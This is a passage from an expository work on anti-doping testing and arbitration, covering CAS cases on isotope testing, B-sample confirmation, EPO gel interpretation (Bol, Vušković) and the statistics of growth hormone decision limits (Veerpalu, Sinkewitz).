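The next dispute was about the isotope measurements. The A and B samples contained the same urine, so their values should have agreed to within about 1 part per thousand, the laboratory's stated uncertainty. The values for one of Tsikhan's steroids differed by 1.60 between the samples. Devyatovskiy's values differed by 1.55 for testosterone and 2.32 for another steroid. The director of the Beijing laboratory attributed only part of the variation to the use of two instruments. Wilhelm Schänzer, who headed the Cologne laboratory and testified for the IOC, thought the conditions of the second run had influenced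 the values in a way that was "not actually explainable".

Martial Saugy, another of the IOC's experts, said the laboratory could not have reported the samples as negative, because the gap between the testosterone and the reference steroid exceeded the limit of 3 and WADA's technical document was clear. The athletes' expert, Paul Scott, answered that "the directors are not robots". He argued that if the data were unreliable, it did not matter that both values were above the limit.

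All the experts agreed that WADA's documents gave no guidance on how much variation was too much, so the arbitrators had to decide for themselves, while stressing that none of them was a scientist. They found that several values probably fell outside the laboratory's acceptable range, "whatever that range may be", and moved the burden of proof to the IOC. The IOC met that burden in Tsikhan's case. The gap between his testosterone and the reference steroid was 6.16 in one sample and 6.80 in the other, both far above the threshold of 3.

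Devyatovskiy's gaps were 4.63 and 5.07. Schänzer called them "borderline" and said he would have looked at the athlete's earlier steroid results before reporting a positive. The Beijing laboratory had never received those results. Saugy produced them on the second day of the hearing, after nearly a year of argument over evidence, and the arbitrators refused to admit them because it was so late.

The laboratory's records raised a more basic doubt about whether the results belonged to the right athletes. An analyst loads small vials of prepared urine into numbered slots on a tray, and the instrument's software lists what is in each slot. Nobody can change the list once the run has started. In Beijing, an analyst interrupted the run to swap vials by hand. Once, the analyst took a reference standard out of slot 3, tested one of the athletes' vials there once, and then replaced that vial with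 another. At least one other athlete's vials were in the same run.

The file the athletes received showed none of this. The laboratory had pasted several lists into one that looked like a single run. The athletes' experts pointed out in March 2009 that the list did not match the results, but the IOC did not explain why until July. At the hearing, the laboratory's director was asked why one sample appeared in two slots and could not recall. He promised an explanation, but it never arrived.

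Anthony Butch, the independent expert, agreed that swapping vials risked attributing one person's result to another, though he did not think this had happened. The risk was more realistic than in Landis's case, where the gaps in the forms mattered only if somebody had sabotaged the sample. In Beijing, an honest analyst could have put a vial in the wrong slot. The arbitrators held that the analyst should have recorded the interruption in the chain of custody, and that the pasted list violated "a fundamental safeguard".

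The laboratory also withheld its validation studies, which the athletes had asked for. These experiments show how closely a method's results agree when a laboratory repeats it, and they might have shown whether differences of 1.5 or 2 were normal in Beijing. The laboratory withheld part of its operating procedures too, and at one point offered to show the relevant section to the arbitrators but not to the athletes. The arbitrators refused the offer. The IOC said it had no control over the laboratory.

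The Court of Arbitration for Sport accepted that laboratories may keep some of this material confidential. But if an athlete asks for a specific item that is critical to their defence and that only the laboratory has, the laboratory's refusal cannot count against the athlete when they try to prove their case.

In June 2010 the arbitrators upheld both appeals, and the two men got their medals back. The arbitrators, like those in Quigley's case, thought testing rules mattered more under strict liability. They called strict application of those rules "the quid pro quo" for strict liability.

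### Chernova and the credible link

The Russian javelin thrower Lada Chernova had already served a two-year ban when she tested positive again in 2012, for a breakdown product of the stimulant bromantan. Russia's anti-doping agency banned her for life. A Russian sports arbitration court set the ban aside that December because the Moscow laboratory had departed from required procedure in several ways, and WADA appealed.

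The Court of Arbitration for Sport decided *CAS 2013/A/3112 World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Lada Chernova* in January 2014. The decision shows how panels read the 2009 wording. An athlete has to prove a specific, not hypothetical, departure from the rules and show that it could "reasonably, and thus credibly," have caused a misreading of the analysis. The arbitrators found no departures in Moscow and restored the life ban.

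They also considered the case of a laboratory without accreditation under ISO 17025, the general international standard for testing laboratories. They held that the missing accreditation would not by itself show that an error could have caused a positive result, and so would not invalidate the test. The laboratory would lose the presumption that it had followed WADA's standard, and the organisation would have to prove that the analysis had done so.

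The runner with the missing record would probably lose under this approach. The departure she points to is specific enough, but she can link it to the result only through a possibility that she cannot investigate.

### Whether harmless errors should count

Landis lost his first hearing by two votes to one. The dissenting arbitrator, Christopher Campbell, was a lawyer and former Olympic wrestler. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel strips Landis of his Tour de France title*, Campbell argued in a 26-page dissent that the laboratory was "not trustworthy" and that Landis should be cleared. He thought the laboratory had made so many errors that there was no reliable evidence of doping.

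His argument points to a weakness in Article 3.2, which tests each departure separately for its effect on the result. A laboratory that makes ten small, harmless errors may also be careless enough to make a serious one that nobody notices. The majority was not persuaded by this argument in Landis's case, and the reprocessed data support their view, since every method gave a positive result.

Strict enforcement of laboratory rules frees some people who have doped. In 2012, Tsikhan lost his silver medal from the 2004 Olympics after the IOC retested his stored sample and found a steroid. Retests of samples from the 2005 world championships were positive for both hammer throwers. These results make the return of their Beijing medals harder to celebrate, though they don't prove that either man doped there. Those who favour tolerance can also argue that acquitting a doper is a poor way to discipline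 a laboratory, because WADA can inspect it or suspend its accreditation.

That would not have helped an innocent athlete whose vial had gone into the wrong slot. WADA's inspections had not caught any such problem either. Its science director told the Beijing panel that the laboratory had always reported satisfactory results, including on six blind test samples for the isotope method since 2006. The altered list was discovered because two athletes with good lawyers and experts kept asking about it.

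An error is easiest to excuse when the panel can see what difference it made, as it could in Landis's case. The laboratory there produced its raw electronic files, which USADA's lawyers said no laboratory had done before in a doping case. In Beijing the arbitrators had only conflicting expert opinions about what might have happened, and under the 2009 wording of Article 3.2 the athletes could easily have lost because they lacked documents that the laboratory would not release. Tolerating harmless errors is reasonable if laboratories have to disclose the data that would reveal a harmful one. The 2009 change made athletes prove more without giving them any new right to that data.

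## Second samples and tests read by eye, 2003 to 2023

An athlete who cannot obtain a laboratory's records can still ask it to test the second bottle. How strongly a matching result supports the first depends on what might have gone wrong with the first bottle, even though two matching results sound close to certain. In the test for EPO, a hormone that stimulates red-cell production, it also depends on how an expert reads an image.

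### What a second bottle can catch

Suppose, with invented numbers, that laboratories test 100,000 clean samples a year, and that handling errors, such as a swapped vial or a splash from another athlete's urine, turn one in 1,000 of them positive. That makes 100 false positives a year from A samples. If such errors affect B samples just as often and independently, the chance that both of an athlete's samples are falsely positive is one in a million. About one clean athlete every ten years would then test positive on both.

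Suppose that one clean athlete in 10,000 has an unusual body chemistry that produces a positive test. This cause is ten times rarer than handling errors and produces ten false A results a year. But both bottles hold urine from the same body, so all ten B samples test positive too. Over ten years, B samples would confirm one false result caused by a handling error and 100 caused by unusual chemistry.

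Urine that spoils before it reaches the laboratory, as Modahl's did, causes the same trouble. Some laboratory mistakes can also recur in the B sample, for instance if the reference sample of the drug is contaminated or the method cannot tell two compounds apart. A second laboratory might notice, but WADA requires the same laboratory to test both bottles unless it approves an exception in writing. The same analyst may also handle both, since WADA dropped the rule against this that had saved Landaluce. One reason to use the same laboratory is that a less sensitive one might miss a drug that is there. But using the same laboratory also means that the B sample mainly checks for accidents.

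If the B analysis is inconclusive or a control sample fails, the laboratory may also repeat the analysis, and the new result replaces the old one. The laboratory must record the reason for the repeat in the documents that the athlete can request.

### Varis and the right to attend

An athlete who watches the laboratory open the B bottle can check that nobody has tampered with it. Kaisa Varis, a Finnish biathlete, tested positive for EPO at a World Cup event in January 2008. She had already served a ban for EPO as a cross-country skier, so the biathlon federation banned her for life. But she had no reasonable chance to attend the opening of her B sample or send someone.

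The Court of Arbitration for Sport annulled the ban in March 2009 (CAS 2008/A/1607). The arbitrators disregarded the B result, which left the A result unconfirmed. They thought the right to attend was important enough to enforce even if all the other evidence pointed to doping. With most laboratory errors, panels ask under Article 3.2 whether the error changed anything, but these arbitrators did not ask whether her presence would have made a difference. It almost certainly would not have, and the right would be worth very little if it applied only when attendance could be shown to matter.

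The 2027 laboratory standard keeps the right but limits it. If delay could spoil the sample or hold up a decision at a major event, the laboratory may set a date at short notice and refuse to change it. If the athlete is absent, an independent witness attends instead. WADA lists EPO-type drugs among the substances for which speed matters, so an athlete in Varis's position might now have to accept the witness.

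Those who attend can watch the laboratory open the second sample, remove urine for testing and reseal it. The director may let the athlete and one representative watch later steps too, but only the laboratory interprets the data. With an EPO test, that interpretation is often in dispute.

### When the two bottles disagree

Bernard Lagat, then running for Kenya, was one of the world's best 1,500-metre runners when his A sample tested positive for EPO in August 2003. He missed the world championships in Paris that month. His B sample did not confirm the result, and the athletics federation cleared him in the autumn.

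The American sprinter Marion Jones was cleared in a similar way in 2006. Her A sample from the national championships in June tested positive for EPO, but her B sample, tested in September, did not. A year later she admitted that she had used a steroid around the time of the 2000 Olympics and had lied to federal investigators about it. Her admission concerned a different drug, several years earlier, so it does not show whether her urine contained EPO in 2006, although many people took it as proof that the B sample had cleared a cheat.

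A mismatch could mean that the A result was wrong, or that the EPO broke down in the B bottle before it was tested. Suppose 100 A samples test positive for EPO, 96 of them really contain it, and it decays beyond detection in four of the matching B bottles. If the B analysis also corrects all four false positives, eight athletes go free, and nobody can tell from the laboratory reports which four of them doped.

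The 2027 standard treats the result as negative for all eight. WADA asks the laboratory to report within seven days what caused the discrepancy.

### How a laboratory reads an EPO gel

Kidneys make EPO naturally, so finding it in urine does not prove doping. Drug manufacturers make a recombinant version, usually in hamster cells, which attach slightly different sugar chains to the protein. These sugars change its electric charge and size, and the laboratory looks for those differences.

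The first test appeared at the Sydney Olympics in 2000 and combined blood and urine measurements, according to Sport Integrity Australia's *EPO*. The urine part separated the different forms of EPO by charge, so that they settled as a ladder of bands in a slab of gel. Laboratories later turned to a method called SAR-PAGE, which separates them mainly by size:

1. The analyst extracts EPO from the urine and mixes it with a detergent that gives the proteins a negative charge.
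2. Each sample goes into its own lane at the top of a gel. An electric field pulls the proteins down, and smaller ones travel faster.
3. The analyst transfers the proteins to a membrane and adds antibodies that stick to EPO and make it glow for a camera.
4. Natural EPO shows up as a compact band. Recombinant EPO is slightly larger, so it stops a little higher up.

An athlete who took a large dose yesterday has an obvious extra band, but a very small dose taken a few days ago may leave only a faint trail above the normal band. This trail is hard to interpret because bands sometimes spread for other reasons.

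Each gel includes samples for comparison. German Sport University Cologne's *Erythropoietin (EPO)* shows an example gel with 20 lanes. Fourteen hold negative samples from athletes, one holds a positive sample, and the rest hold reference forms of EPO and a urine sample to which the Cologne laboratory had added the drug. Software adjusts the contrast before anyone interprets the image, so how dark a faint trail looks depends partly on the processing.

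WADA's rule for the older, charge-based gels was close to a count. Under the 2014 criteria that Cologne cites, a sample was positive if at least two bands in the region typical of the drug were more intense than the strongest band in the natural region. Deciding whether a single band has a suspicious trail is harder to reduce to a count. Explicit rules do not prevent every mismatch, though, since Lagat's and Jones's samples date from the years when the charge-based test was in use.

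WADA's main safeguard is a second reader. A laboratory must get an outside opinion before it reports an adverse or atypical finding for EPO, and WADA requires this for only a few other tests. Sport Integrity Australia's *Statement on the Peter Bol matter* specifies that the opinion comes from an expert in WADA's EPO working group. The laboratory that did the analysis remains responsible for the result.

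The second reader is less independent than a second bottle would be in the handling example, because both readers look at the same image. The second reader also presumably knows that the first suspects doping, since a laboratory has little reason to ask for a second reading otherwise. The B sample gives a new image, but of the same urine. Suppose that readers mistake an ambiguous trail for doping in 1 in 1,000 clean samples, and that in half of those cases they make the same mistake on the B sample. With 100,000 clean samples a year, 50 athletes a year would test positive twice. Handling errors that were equally common but independent between bottles would produce one such athlete in ten years.

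### The criticism of reading by eye

Three Norwegian biologists, Nissen-Meyer, Skotland and Boye, have argued against this kind of test for years. In *Are doping tests in sports trustworthy?* (2022), they say that WADA's tests for most substances have no decision limit. A lower limit catches more users but also more innocent people. Without any limit, they write, nobody can work out how often the test misses users or flags innocent people. They quote staff of WADA laboratories as saying "we know it when we see it".

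Nissen-Meyer and colleagues' main EPO example is Steven Colvert, an Irish sprinter who received a two-year ban after a test in 2014. The Cologne laboratory saw a slight spreading above his natural EPO band and attributed it to the drug. They reply that the spreading was hard to see and not much different from that in neighbouring lanes, which held urine from athletes who had not taken the drug. If they are right about those lanes, this is a serious objection, because laboratories run clean samples on the same gel to show what a clean sample looks like that day.

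When Colvert's defence raised these doubts, representatives of two WADA laboratories answered that in a sample with so little recombinant EPO "you need to be expert to clearly identify it". The critics say this is not a scientific argument. It does make some sense, because radiologists also see things in a scan that a lay person would miss. But researchers can check radiologists' readings against what surgeons and later scans find, whereas a doping laboratory seldom learns whether an athlete it reported had taken EPO.

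In the critics' second EPO case, Benedikt Karus, a German medical student and amateur runner, received a four-year ban after the same laboratory found recombinant EPO in his A sample. Nissen-Meyer and colleagues believe that much or all of it had leaked across the gel from neighbouring lanes, where the laboratory had placed the drug as a control. The WADA-accredited laboratory in Tokyo tested the sample with mass spectrometry and found no recombinant EPO. That counts in Karus's favour, but how much depends on whether Tokyo's method could have detected such a small amount.

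They also describe a case in which the judgement was about whether to report a low level of a drug, rather than how to read a gel. Evi Sachenbacher-Stehle, a German biathlete, tested positive for a tiny amount of a stimulant at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, probably from contaminated tea. Grigory Rodchenkov, who ran the Sochi laboratory, later wrote that he would normally have let such a low level pass. The laboratory needed some positive results, partly because it was not reporting the Russian ones. Rodchenkov is not an ideal witness, but this admission reflects badly on him. Reporting her was within the rules.

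The critics want WADA to set a clear decision limit for every drug, and they accept that a few cheats would escape. This is straightforward for a stimulant but would be difficult for EPO, because the evidence is the shape of a band as well as its strength, and athletes who take small doses late in the evening may have only a trace left when a collection officer arrives. A limit high enough to exclude every ambiguous trail might also miss most of those athletes.

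They also overstate the case in saying that error rates cannot be known without a limit. A test organiser can give readers images from people known to have taken EPO and people known not to have, and count the mistakes. WADA regularly sends laboratories samples whose contents it knows. But when a laboratory knows that a sample is an exercise, WADA does not normally let it ask for a second opinion, so these exercises test only the first reader. To test both readers together, as they work in a real case, WADA has to send samples that look like ordinary ones.

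In litigation, WADA has defended the readers' competence and relied on the presumption that an approved method is scientifically valid. Neither answer shows an athlete how often trained readers see EPO in a clean sample, which is the figure the critics are asking for.

### Peter Bol

Peter Bol finished fourth in the 800 metres at the Tokyo Olympics and was one of Australia's best-known athletes. He gave a urine sample on 11 October 2022. On 10 January 2023 the Australian athletics federation suspended him, as the rules required, because a WADA-accredited laboratory had reported recombinant EPO in his A sample. The laboratory had to get an outside opinion before reporting this, so more than one expert had considered the test image. The news leaked, and Bol said publicly that he was innocent.

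In February the B sample came back as an atypical finding. The athletics federation had to lift the suspension because the B sample had not confirmed the A sample. But Sport Integrity Australia, the national anti-doping agency, kept the case open.

Bol's lawyers attacked the decision to continue. In Global Sports Advocates' *Sport Integrity Australia's mishandling of Peter Bol's case*, they said it had been wrong to find EPO in his urine at all and that there was no other evidence that he had used it. They relied on the chemist David Chen, who thought the laboratory had put too much of Bol's sample on the gel.

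In *Expert Opinion of Dr. David D. Y. Chen*, Chen wrote that good practice is to adjust the amount loaded on the gel so that the athlete's band is about as intense as the one from clean urine beside it. An overloaded band can spread and leave a trail that resembles the drug, which makes the comparison unfair. He cited a 2013 paper in which Christiane Ayotte, the Montreal laboratory head who had testified against Landis, and her colleagues wrote that gels could have difficulty showing some forms of recombinant EPO alongside the natural hormone. That passage is about failing to detect the drug, so it supports his view that the gels are imperfect more than his view that this one gave a false positive.

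The laboratory had used 15 millilitres of urine, the most that WADA's guidelines allowed. Chen thought this was too much for many athletes, though The Conversation's *What went wrong in Peter Bol's doping case* pointed out that the published letter did not explain why. If Chen was right, the laboratory could have followed every rule and still produced a misleading image. Article 3.2 would then have been of little use to Bol, because an athlete relying on it must first show that the laboratory departed from the rules.

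Sport Integrity Australia sent the samples to a different accredited laboratory and consulted a different EPO expert. It also asked WADA how the analysis should work. Another athlete's lawyers said the new tests took place more than eight months after Bol gave the urine. On 1 August 2023, Sport Integrity Australia announced that the new tests had produced "varying expert opinions" on whether the sample was positive or negative. The A sample was now reported as negative, and the agency dropped the case.

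Bol called the original result a false positive. The athletics federation told reporters that the case raised "several serious questions" about how laboratories analyse EPO, according to ESPN. AAP's *Peter Bol exonerated as anti-doping case is dropped* (2023) reported that Bol had returned to racing in June and qualified for the world championships by running just over 1 minute 44 seconds.

WADA said on the same day that it had no reason to doubt the method but would assess the review process in light of the case. *Peter Bol: a case study in the need for interpretation transparency*, written later that year, criticised WADA for still not explaining why the findings differed or saying when the review would finish. WADA's lawyers afterwards denied that anyone had accepted the result as a false positive. They said the case ended because the B sample did not confirm the A sample, and that this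 had happened before with EPO because the hormone is unstable in urine.

Decay could explain a weaker B result, and a negative one after eight months, but it does not explain well why experts disagreed about how to report the sample. If they had all seen the trail fade, they should have agreed that it was gone. It seems more likely that the images were close to the limit of what the criteria could decide, and that a different pair of experts might have cleared Bol in January or charged him in August.

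The checks did work for him, but the agency had to investigate only once the B sample failed to match, and another laboratory and another expert looked at his urine only after that.

### Vušković

Mario Vušković, a Croatian footballer, did not have his sample analysed by a second laboratory. He gave it at his club's training ground in Hamburg on 16 September 2022, less than four weeks before Bol gave his. The laboratory in Kreischa, near Dresden, tested both bottles and reported recombinant EPO in each. The Court of Arbitration for Sport's record of his appeal, *CAS 2023/A/9550 Mario Vušković v. German Football Association* (2024), shows that Yvette Dehnes, the director of the Oslo laboratory, gave both second opinions, on the A sample in November and on the B sample in December.

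Vušković's lawyers had also represented Bol, and they again called Chen, who again blamed overloading. The German football association answered that Kreischa had used only 10 millilitres of urine, well below the 15 that Chen had objected to in Australia. The smaller volume weakens his argument but doesn't refute it, because overloading depends on the amount of protein, and 10 millilitres of concentrated urine can contain more protein than 15 millilitres of dilute urine.

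WADA's experts compared the images from the two cases. They described a very faint trail in Bol's A sample and one "too weak" to meet the criteria in his B sample. They said the drug showed more strongly in both of Vušković's samples. WADA dismissed Chen's analysis as the work of someone without practical experience of the test.

The footballer asked for a further analysis of his urine. The association's tribunal refused because the rules did not provide for one. His lawyers said that the German anti-doping agency had been willing but WADA had blocked it. The association thought that retesting every sample with two matching results would be an unnecessary burden. That is fair as a general policy, but if the complaint is that one laboratory misread both images, a match between its two readings cannot rule that out.

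The tribunal banned Vušković for two years because it considered the usual four disproportionate for a 21-year-old team player. Football Legal's *CAS 2023/A/9550 Mario Vušković v. DFB & NADA Germany* (2024) reports that the arbitrators on appeal confirmed the presence of recombinant EPO and imposed the full four years. His images may well have been much clearer than Bol's, but an outsider has to rely largely on experts to judge that, and several of them run or work in WADA-accredited laboratories.

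### A gene that resembles doping

In the early 2020s, scientists investigating odd results from Chinese athletes found an inherited cause. The athletes' samples showed two EPO bands, a normal one and a heavier one above it, roughly what a laboratory expects from someone who has injected the drug. The athletes carried c.577del, a variant of the EPO gene with one letter of DNA missing near the end.

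Cells read a gene in groups of three letters until they reach a group that means "stop". The missing letter shifts the groups, so the cell reads past the usual stop and makes a longer protein. Most carriers have one normal copy of the gene and one variant copy, so they produce both sizes of EPO. The variant is rare and occurs mainly in people of East Asian descent.

This is the unusual body chemistry in the worked example. A carrier's B sample shows the same two bands as the A sample, and another laboratory would see them too. A second reader who had never heard of the variant would probably agree with the first. Recognising the problem took genetic work, and a DNA test can show whether an athlete carries the variant. WADA revised its EPO criteria to account for the variant.

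WADA has revised those criteria several times. Vušković's case fell under the 2022 edition, and his arbitrators had to decide whether they could consider the next one, TD2024EPO, which is dated 11 March 2024 and took effect on 15 June. WADA's science department and the EPO working group drafted it, so the group that supplies second opinions also helps write the criteria. Its members know the test better than almost anyone, but they are also the least likely to notice a mistake they share.

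The 2027 standard gives athletes some benefit from such revisions. If a new edition sets stricter criteria for identifying a drug on a gel, WADA requires laboratories to apply them as soon as it publishes the edition, even before the official start date. A sample that meets only the old criteria then counts as negative.

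## Setting the limit: the growth hormone cases, 2009 to 2015

Critics of reading gels by eye want WADA to set a decision limit for every drug. The growth hormone test has had one since 2010. Three athletes who exceeded it in 2011 argued that WADA had calculated it badly, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) acquitted one of them because nobody could show the arbitrators that the limit was correct.

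### A margin for measurement error

For medicines that athletes may use up to a certain dose, WADA calculates the decision limit by adding a margin for measurement error to the threshold.

The size of the margin depends on the standard uncertainty, which describes how far measurements typically scatter around the true value. If the errors follow a bell curve, 95 per cent of measurements fall below the true value plus 1.645 times the standard uncertainty. This gives the formula:

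decision limit = threshold + 1.645 × standard uncertainty

For salbutamol, an asthma drug, the threshold is 1,000 nanograms per millilitre of urine, and WADA allows for a standard uncertainty of 100. Adding a margin of 164.5 gives 1,164.5, which WADA rounds up to a limit of 1,200. The rounding reduces the chance that an athlete whose true concentration is exactly 1,000 will test above the limit from 5 per cent to about 2 per cent.

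The margin also protects some athletes who are over the threshold. If the true concentration is 1,150, about seven in ten measurements will be below 1,200. The formula does not address whether a permitted dose can raise the concentration in an athlete's urine above the limit, which was the question behind the later salbutamol disputes.

### A limit drawn from other athletes

Everyone's blood contains some growth hormone, and there is no permitted dose on which to base a limit. For natural substances like this, WADA tests a group of people it presumes to be clean, called a reference population, and sets the limit high enough that very few clean people should exceed it. For growth hormone it aimed for one in 10,000, or a "specificity" of 99.99 per cent. The limit needs no separate margin for measurement error, because the reference results already include such errors.

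A reference population of elite athletes probably includes some who dope. If WADA leaves their results in, the limit rises and more dopers go undetected. But removing every suspiciously high result may also exclude clean athletes whose results are naturally high, the people the limit is meant to protect.

### The growth hormone test

The pituitary gland, at the base of the brain, releases growth hormone in about ten pulses a day. The concentration in the blood can be 500 times higher during a pulse than between pulses, so a high level does not prove doping. Synthetic growth hormone is also chemically identical to the main natural form.

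The test works because the pituitary gland makes several forms of growth hormone, called isoforms, while the drug contains only the main one. An injection adds more of the main form and also suppresses the body's own production, so the other forms become scarce. *Growth hormone*, a review, reports that this change is detectable for only 12 to 36 hours after an injection.

A laboratory tests the blood with two kits, each containing two assays. The antibodies in the "rec" assay bind mainly to the form of growth hormone found in the drug, and those in the "pit" assay bind to a wider range of natural forms. The laboratory divides the rec result by the pit result. A clean person still has a rec result, because the body makes that form too, but the ratio should stay fairly stable as the total amount of hormone rises and falls.

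WADA's 2010 guidelines required both the A and B samples to exceed the limit on both kits, so a case failed if any of the four ratios was too low. The two kits use different antibodies to capture the hormone, so a substance that interferes with one may not affect the other. Using both kits is less effective at identifying an unusual natural mixture of isoforms, which could raise both ratios.

### Veerpalu's four ratios

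Andrus Veerpalu, an Estonian cross-country skier, had won two Olympic gold medals. A WADA officer took his blood on 29 January 2011, and the Cologne laboratory reported growth hormone in the A sample two weeks later. Veerpalu retired on 23 February, aged 40, on the opening day of the world championships in Oslo. The B sample was positive too.

The International Ski Federation's doping panel banned him for three years. It said it was not in a position to review a testing method that WADA had approved. The arbitrators on appeal were willing to do so. The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2011/A/2566 Andrus Veerpalu v. International Ski Federation* (2013) gives these results:

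| | Kit 1 | Kit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for men | 1.81 | 1.68 |
| A sample | 2.62 | 3.07 |
| B sample | 2.73 | 2.00 |

The prosecution's weakest result was the 2.00 on kit 2. There was some argument about whether the laboratory had rounded it up from 1.96, but both figures exceeded the limit, so Veerpalu needed the arbitrators to doubt the limit itself.

### Where 1.81 and 1.68 came from

WADA calculated both limits from a 2009 study of 300 athletes, whose samples came from the athletics world championships and the German anti-doping agency. Many samples contained too little growth hormone to use. That left 109 white men and 45 men of African origin for kit 1, and 117 white men and 48 men of African origin for kit 2.

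The African group tended to have higher ratios, so WADA calculated a separate limit for each group and chose the higher one, which came from the African group. The published limits therefore depended on 45 men for kit 1 and 48 for kit 2.

WADA also had to choose a curve to describe how the ratios were distributed. It considered a lognormal curve, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve, and a gamma curve, which is also lopsided but usually has a thinner upper tail. Both fitted the 2009 data. WADA chose the lognormal because its higher limit gave clean athletes more protection.

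WADA then checked the limits against results from routine testing. In 2009 and 2010, this added 711 men's samples for kit 1 but only 38 for kit 2, one of which gave an extreme value. To reduce the effect of that value, WADA combined the new samples with those from 2009, which gave it 142 men's samples for kit 2. It had no more than that when it published the limits in June 2010 or when its officer took Veerpalu's blood.

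A further check in 2010 and 2011 used 1,297 men's samples for kit 1 and 352 for kit 2. WADA left out seven samples because they looked suspicious, came from people known to have taken growth hormone, or had reached the laboratory in poor condition.

The lognormal curve fitted badly in both checks. Statisticians test fit with a p-value, the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the one observed if the curve is correct. The lognormal curve had a p-value of 0.04 in the earlier check and below 0.01 in the later one, while the gamma curve had 0.53 and 0.243. WADA used the gamma curve, which gave limits below the published ones, and concluded that the published limits were safe.

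### What 45 athletes can show

The limit is supposed to mark the 99.99th percentile, the ratio that only one clean man in 10,000 exceeds. The chance that a random group of 45 clean men includes even one such man is:

1 − 0.9999⁴⁵ ≈ 0.0045, or 0.45 per cent

A sample of 48 men has a 0.48 per cent chance of including at least one whose value falls in the region where WADA was placing the limit. WADA would have needed about 30,000 men to raise that chance to 95 per cent. With 45, it almost certainly had no observations in that region, and it set the limit by extending a curve.

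Suppose, with invented numbers, that clean men's ratios average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.20. The two curves then give:

| | 95th percentile | 99.99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 1.16 | 1.94 |
| Gamma | 1.15 | 1.76 |

The curves almost agree at the 95th percentile, where a group of 45 provides a little evidence. At the 99.99th percentile they differ by 0.18, so a man with a ratio of 1.85 would be over the limit set from one curve and under the limit set from the other.

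The small group is a problem even if the curve is right. In the same example, if the ratios really are lognormal and WADA estimates their average and spread from 45 men, the estimated limit could easily fall anywhere between about 1.6 and 2.4, although the correct value is 1.94. Choosing the more cautious curve does not remove that uncertainty. It mattered for Veerpalu because his lowest ratio, 2.00, was within that range.

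### Why the arbitrators acquitted Veerpalu

The ski federation argued that the presumption in favour of accredited laboratories also covered the test's validity. The arbitrators presumed only that the Cologne laboratory had followed the rules, and they required the federation to prove that the method and its limits were scientifically sound.

The arbitrators found the test itself reliable. Veerpalu had blamed his result on the storage of his blood, hard training and altitude, and had pointed out that the kits were labelled "for research only", but these arguments did not persuade them.

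The federation failed to prove the same of the limits. The arbitrators thought 45 and 48 men were too few, and they could not work out which samples WADA had left out of its studies or whether it had good reasons. The federation said that WADA had excluded people who had admitted using growth hormone, had medical permission for it or had not contested a positive test, as well as samples that were very high and atypical. Excluding a sample for that last reason alone is circular, because the athlete's high ratio is then both the evidence of doping and the reason for leaving the athlete out of the data used to set the limit.

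The change of curve did the most damage to the federation's case. Its experts had told the arbitrators that the limits came from a lognormal curve, which was true of the published figures. One expert also testified that the larger sets of samples fitted this curve. In December 2012, six months after the hearing, the federation revealed in reply to a second round of written questions that WADA had used the gamma curve for the later checks. The arbitrators believed that the lognormal curve would have produced significantly higher limits from the same data.

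WADA had a reasonable scientific case. Many curves fit 45 values fairly well, and a larger set of data can show that one of them is wrong. The arbitrators accepted that the lognormal fitted the later data badly and that different data can fit different curves. But they thought that the true spread of ratios in the population should not change between studies. If the gamma curve was right, the later studies could not confirm the calculation behind the published limits, though they could still show that the limits themselves were high enough. The arbitrators were not satisfied that the studies showed this, particularly for kit 2.

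No independent scientist had reviewed the calculations in a journal, so the arbitrators could rely only on WADA's changing account. They did not find that the limits were wrong or that anyone had meant to mislead them.

In March 2013 the Court of Arbitration for Sport overturned the ban, although it noted "many factors" suggesting that Veerpalu had taken growth hormone. The federation had also claimed that he had admitted doping. It relied partly on a text message from an Estonian ski official about whether to open the B sample, but the arbitrators found no admission in the message.

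The court's secretary general, Matthieu Reeb, told FasterSkier that the outcome was "more a technicality", since the arbitrators could not exonerate Veerpalu either. The problem was more serious than that, because all four ratios had to exceed their limits, and nobody could be confident that 2.00 exceeded the limit for kit 2 if it was unclear where that limit belonged. The arbitrators did not have to decide whether one false positive in 10,000 was an acceptable risk, because neither side had questioned it.

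### A larger study

WADA then asked statisticians at McGill University in Montreal and at a university in Paris to recalculate the limits. The resulting peer-reviewed paper, *hGH isoform differential immunoassays applied to blood samples from athletes* (Hanley, Saarela and colleagues, 2014), used 21,943 ratios that accredited laboratories had measured between 2009 and 2013. These included 10,155 ratios for men on kit 1 and 5,092 for men on kit 2.

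The statisticians documented that they removed data from nine athletes who had admitted using growth hormone or had accepted a sanction without challenging the result. They kept other suspicious values, however extreme, including those of three men who were contesting positive tests. If any of the athletes they kept had doped, their values would tend to raise the limit, which favours the accused.

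Even this study had to estimate the limit from a fitted curve, because a group of 5,092 clean men has only about a 40 per cent chance of including one above the 99.99th percentile. But having so many results makes the estimate much more precise, provided the curve is right. In the invented example, the likely range for the estimated limit narrows from 1.6–2.4 to 1.90–1.98.

WADA (2014) issued new limits in revised guidelines on 30 January. The limit for men stayed at 1.81 on kit 1 and rose from 1.68 to 1.87 on kit 2. According to the German anti-doping agency, the estimates for kit 2 lay between 1.67 and 1.77, and the published limit was the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence range.

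The study supports both sides of the earlier dispute. WADA's figures from a few dozen men turned out to be close, but the limit that changed was the one for kit 2, which the arbitrators had doubted most.

### Sinkewitz and a verdict without the limit

Patrick Sinkewitz, a German cyclist, gave blood at 6.20 a.m. on 27 February 2011, before a race in Lugano. The Lausanne laboratory measured ratios of 2.45 on kit 1 and 2.43 on kit 2 in his A sample, and 3.16 and 2.34 in his B sample. A German arbitrator acquitted him in June 2012 because WADA had not documented the limits well enough, and the German anti-doping agency appealed.

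In the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2012/A/2857 Nationale Anti-Doping Agentur Deutschland v. Patrick Sinkewitz* (2014), the arbitrators gave the agency a way around the Veerpalu decision. They observed that the limits appeared only in WADA's guidelines, which were recommendations to laboratories. The rule Sinkewitz had allegedly broken prohibited the presence of growth hormone from outside the body and mentioned no ratio.

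On this view, laboratories use a decision limit to decide when to report a result, but the limit does not define the offence. A panel has to weigh a ratio above the limit as evidence of doping, and an athlete with a lower ratio may still have broken the rules. The agency could therefore win even if the limits were unreliable, as long as it proved by other means that the ratios came from the drug.

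The arbitrators asked the experts to judge Sinkewitz's ratios as if the limits did not exist. Six experts, including Christiane Ayotte of the Montreal laboratory and Martial Saugy of the Lausanne laboratory, considered the ratios clearly abnormal. Sinkewitz's experts replied that the data were too limited to rule out a natural cause. Sinkewitz argued that a proper calculation would put the limits at 3 or higher, which would have cleared him.

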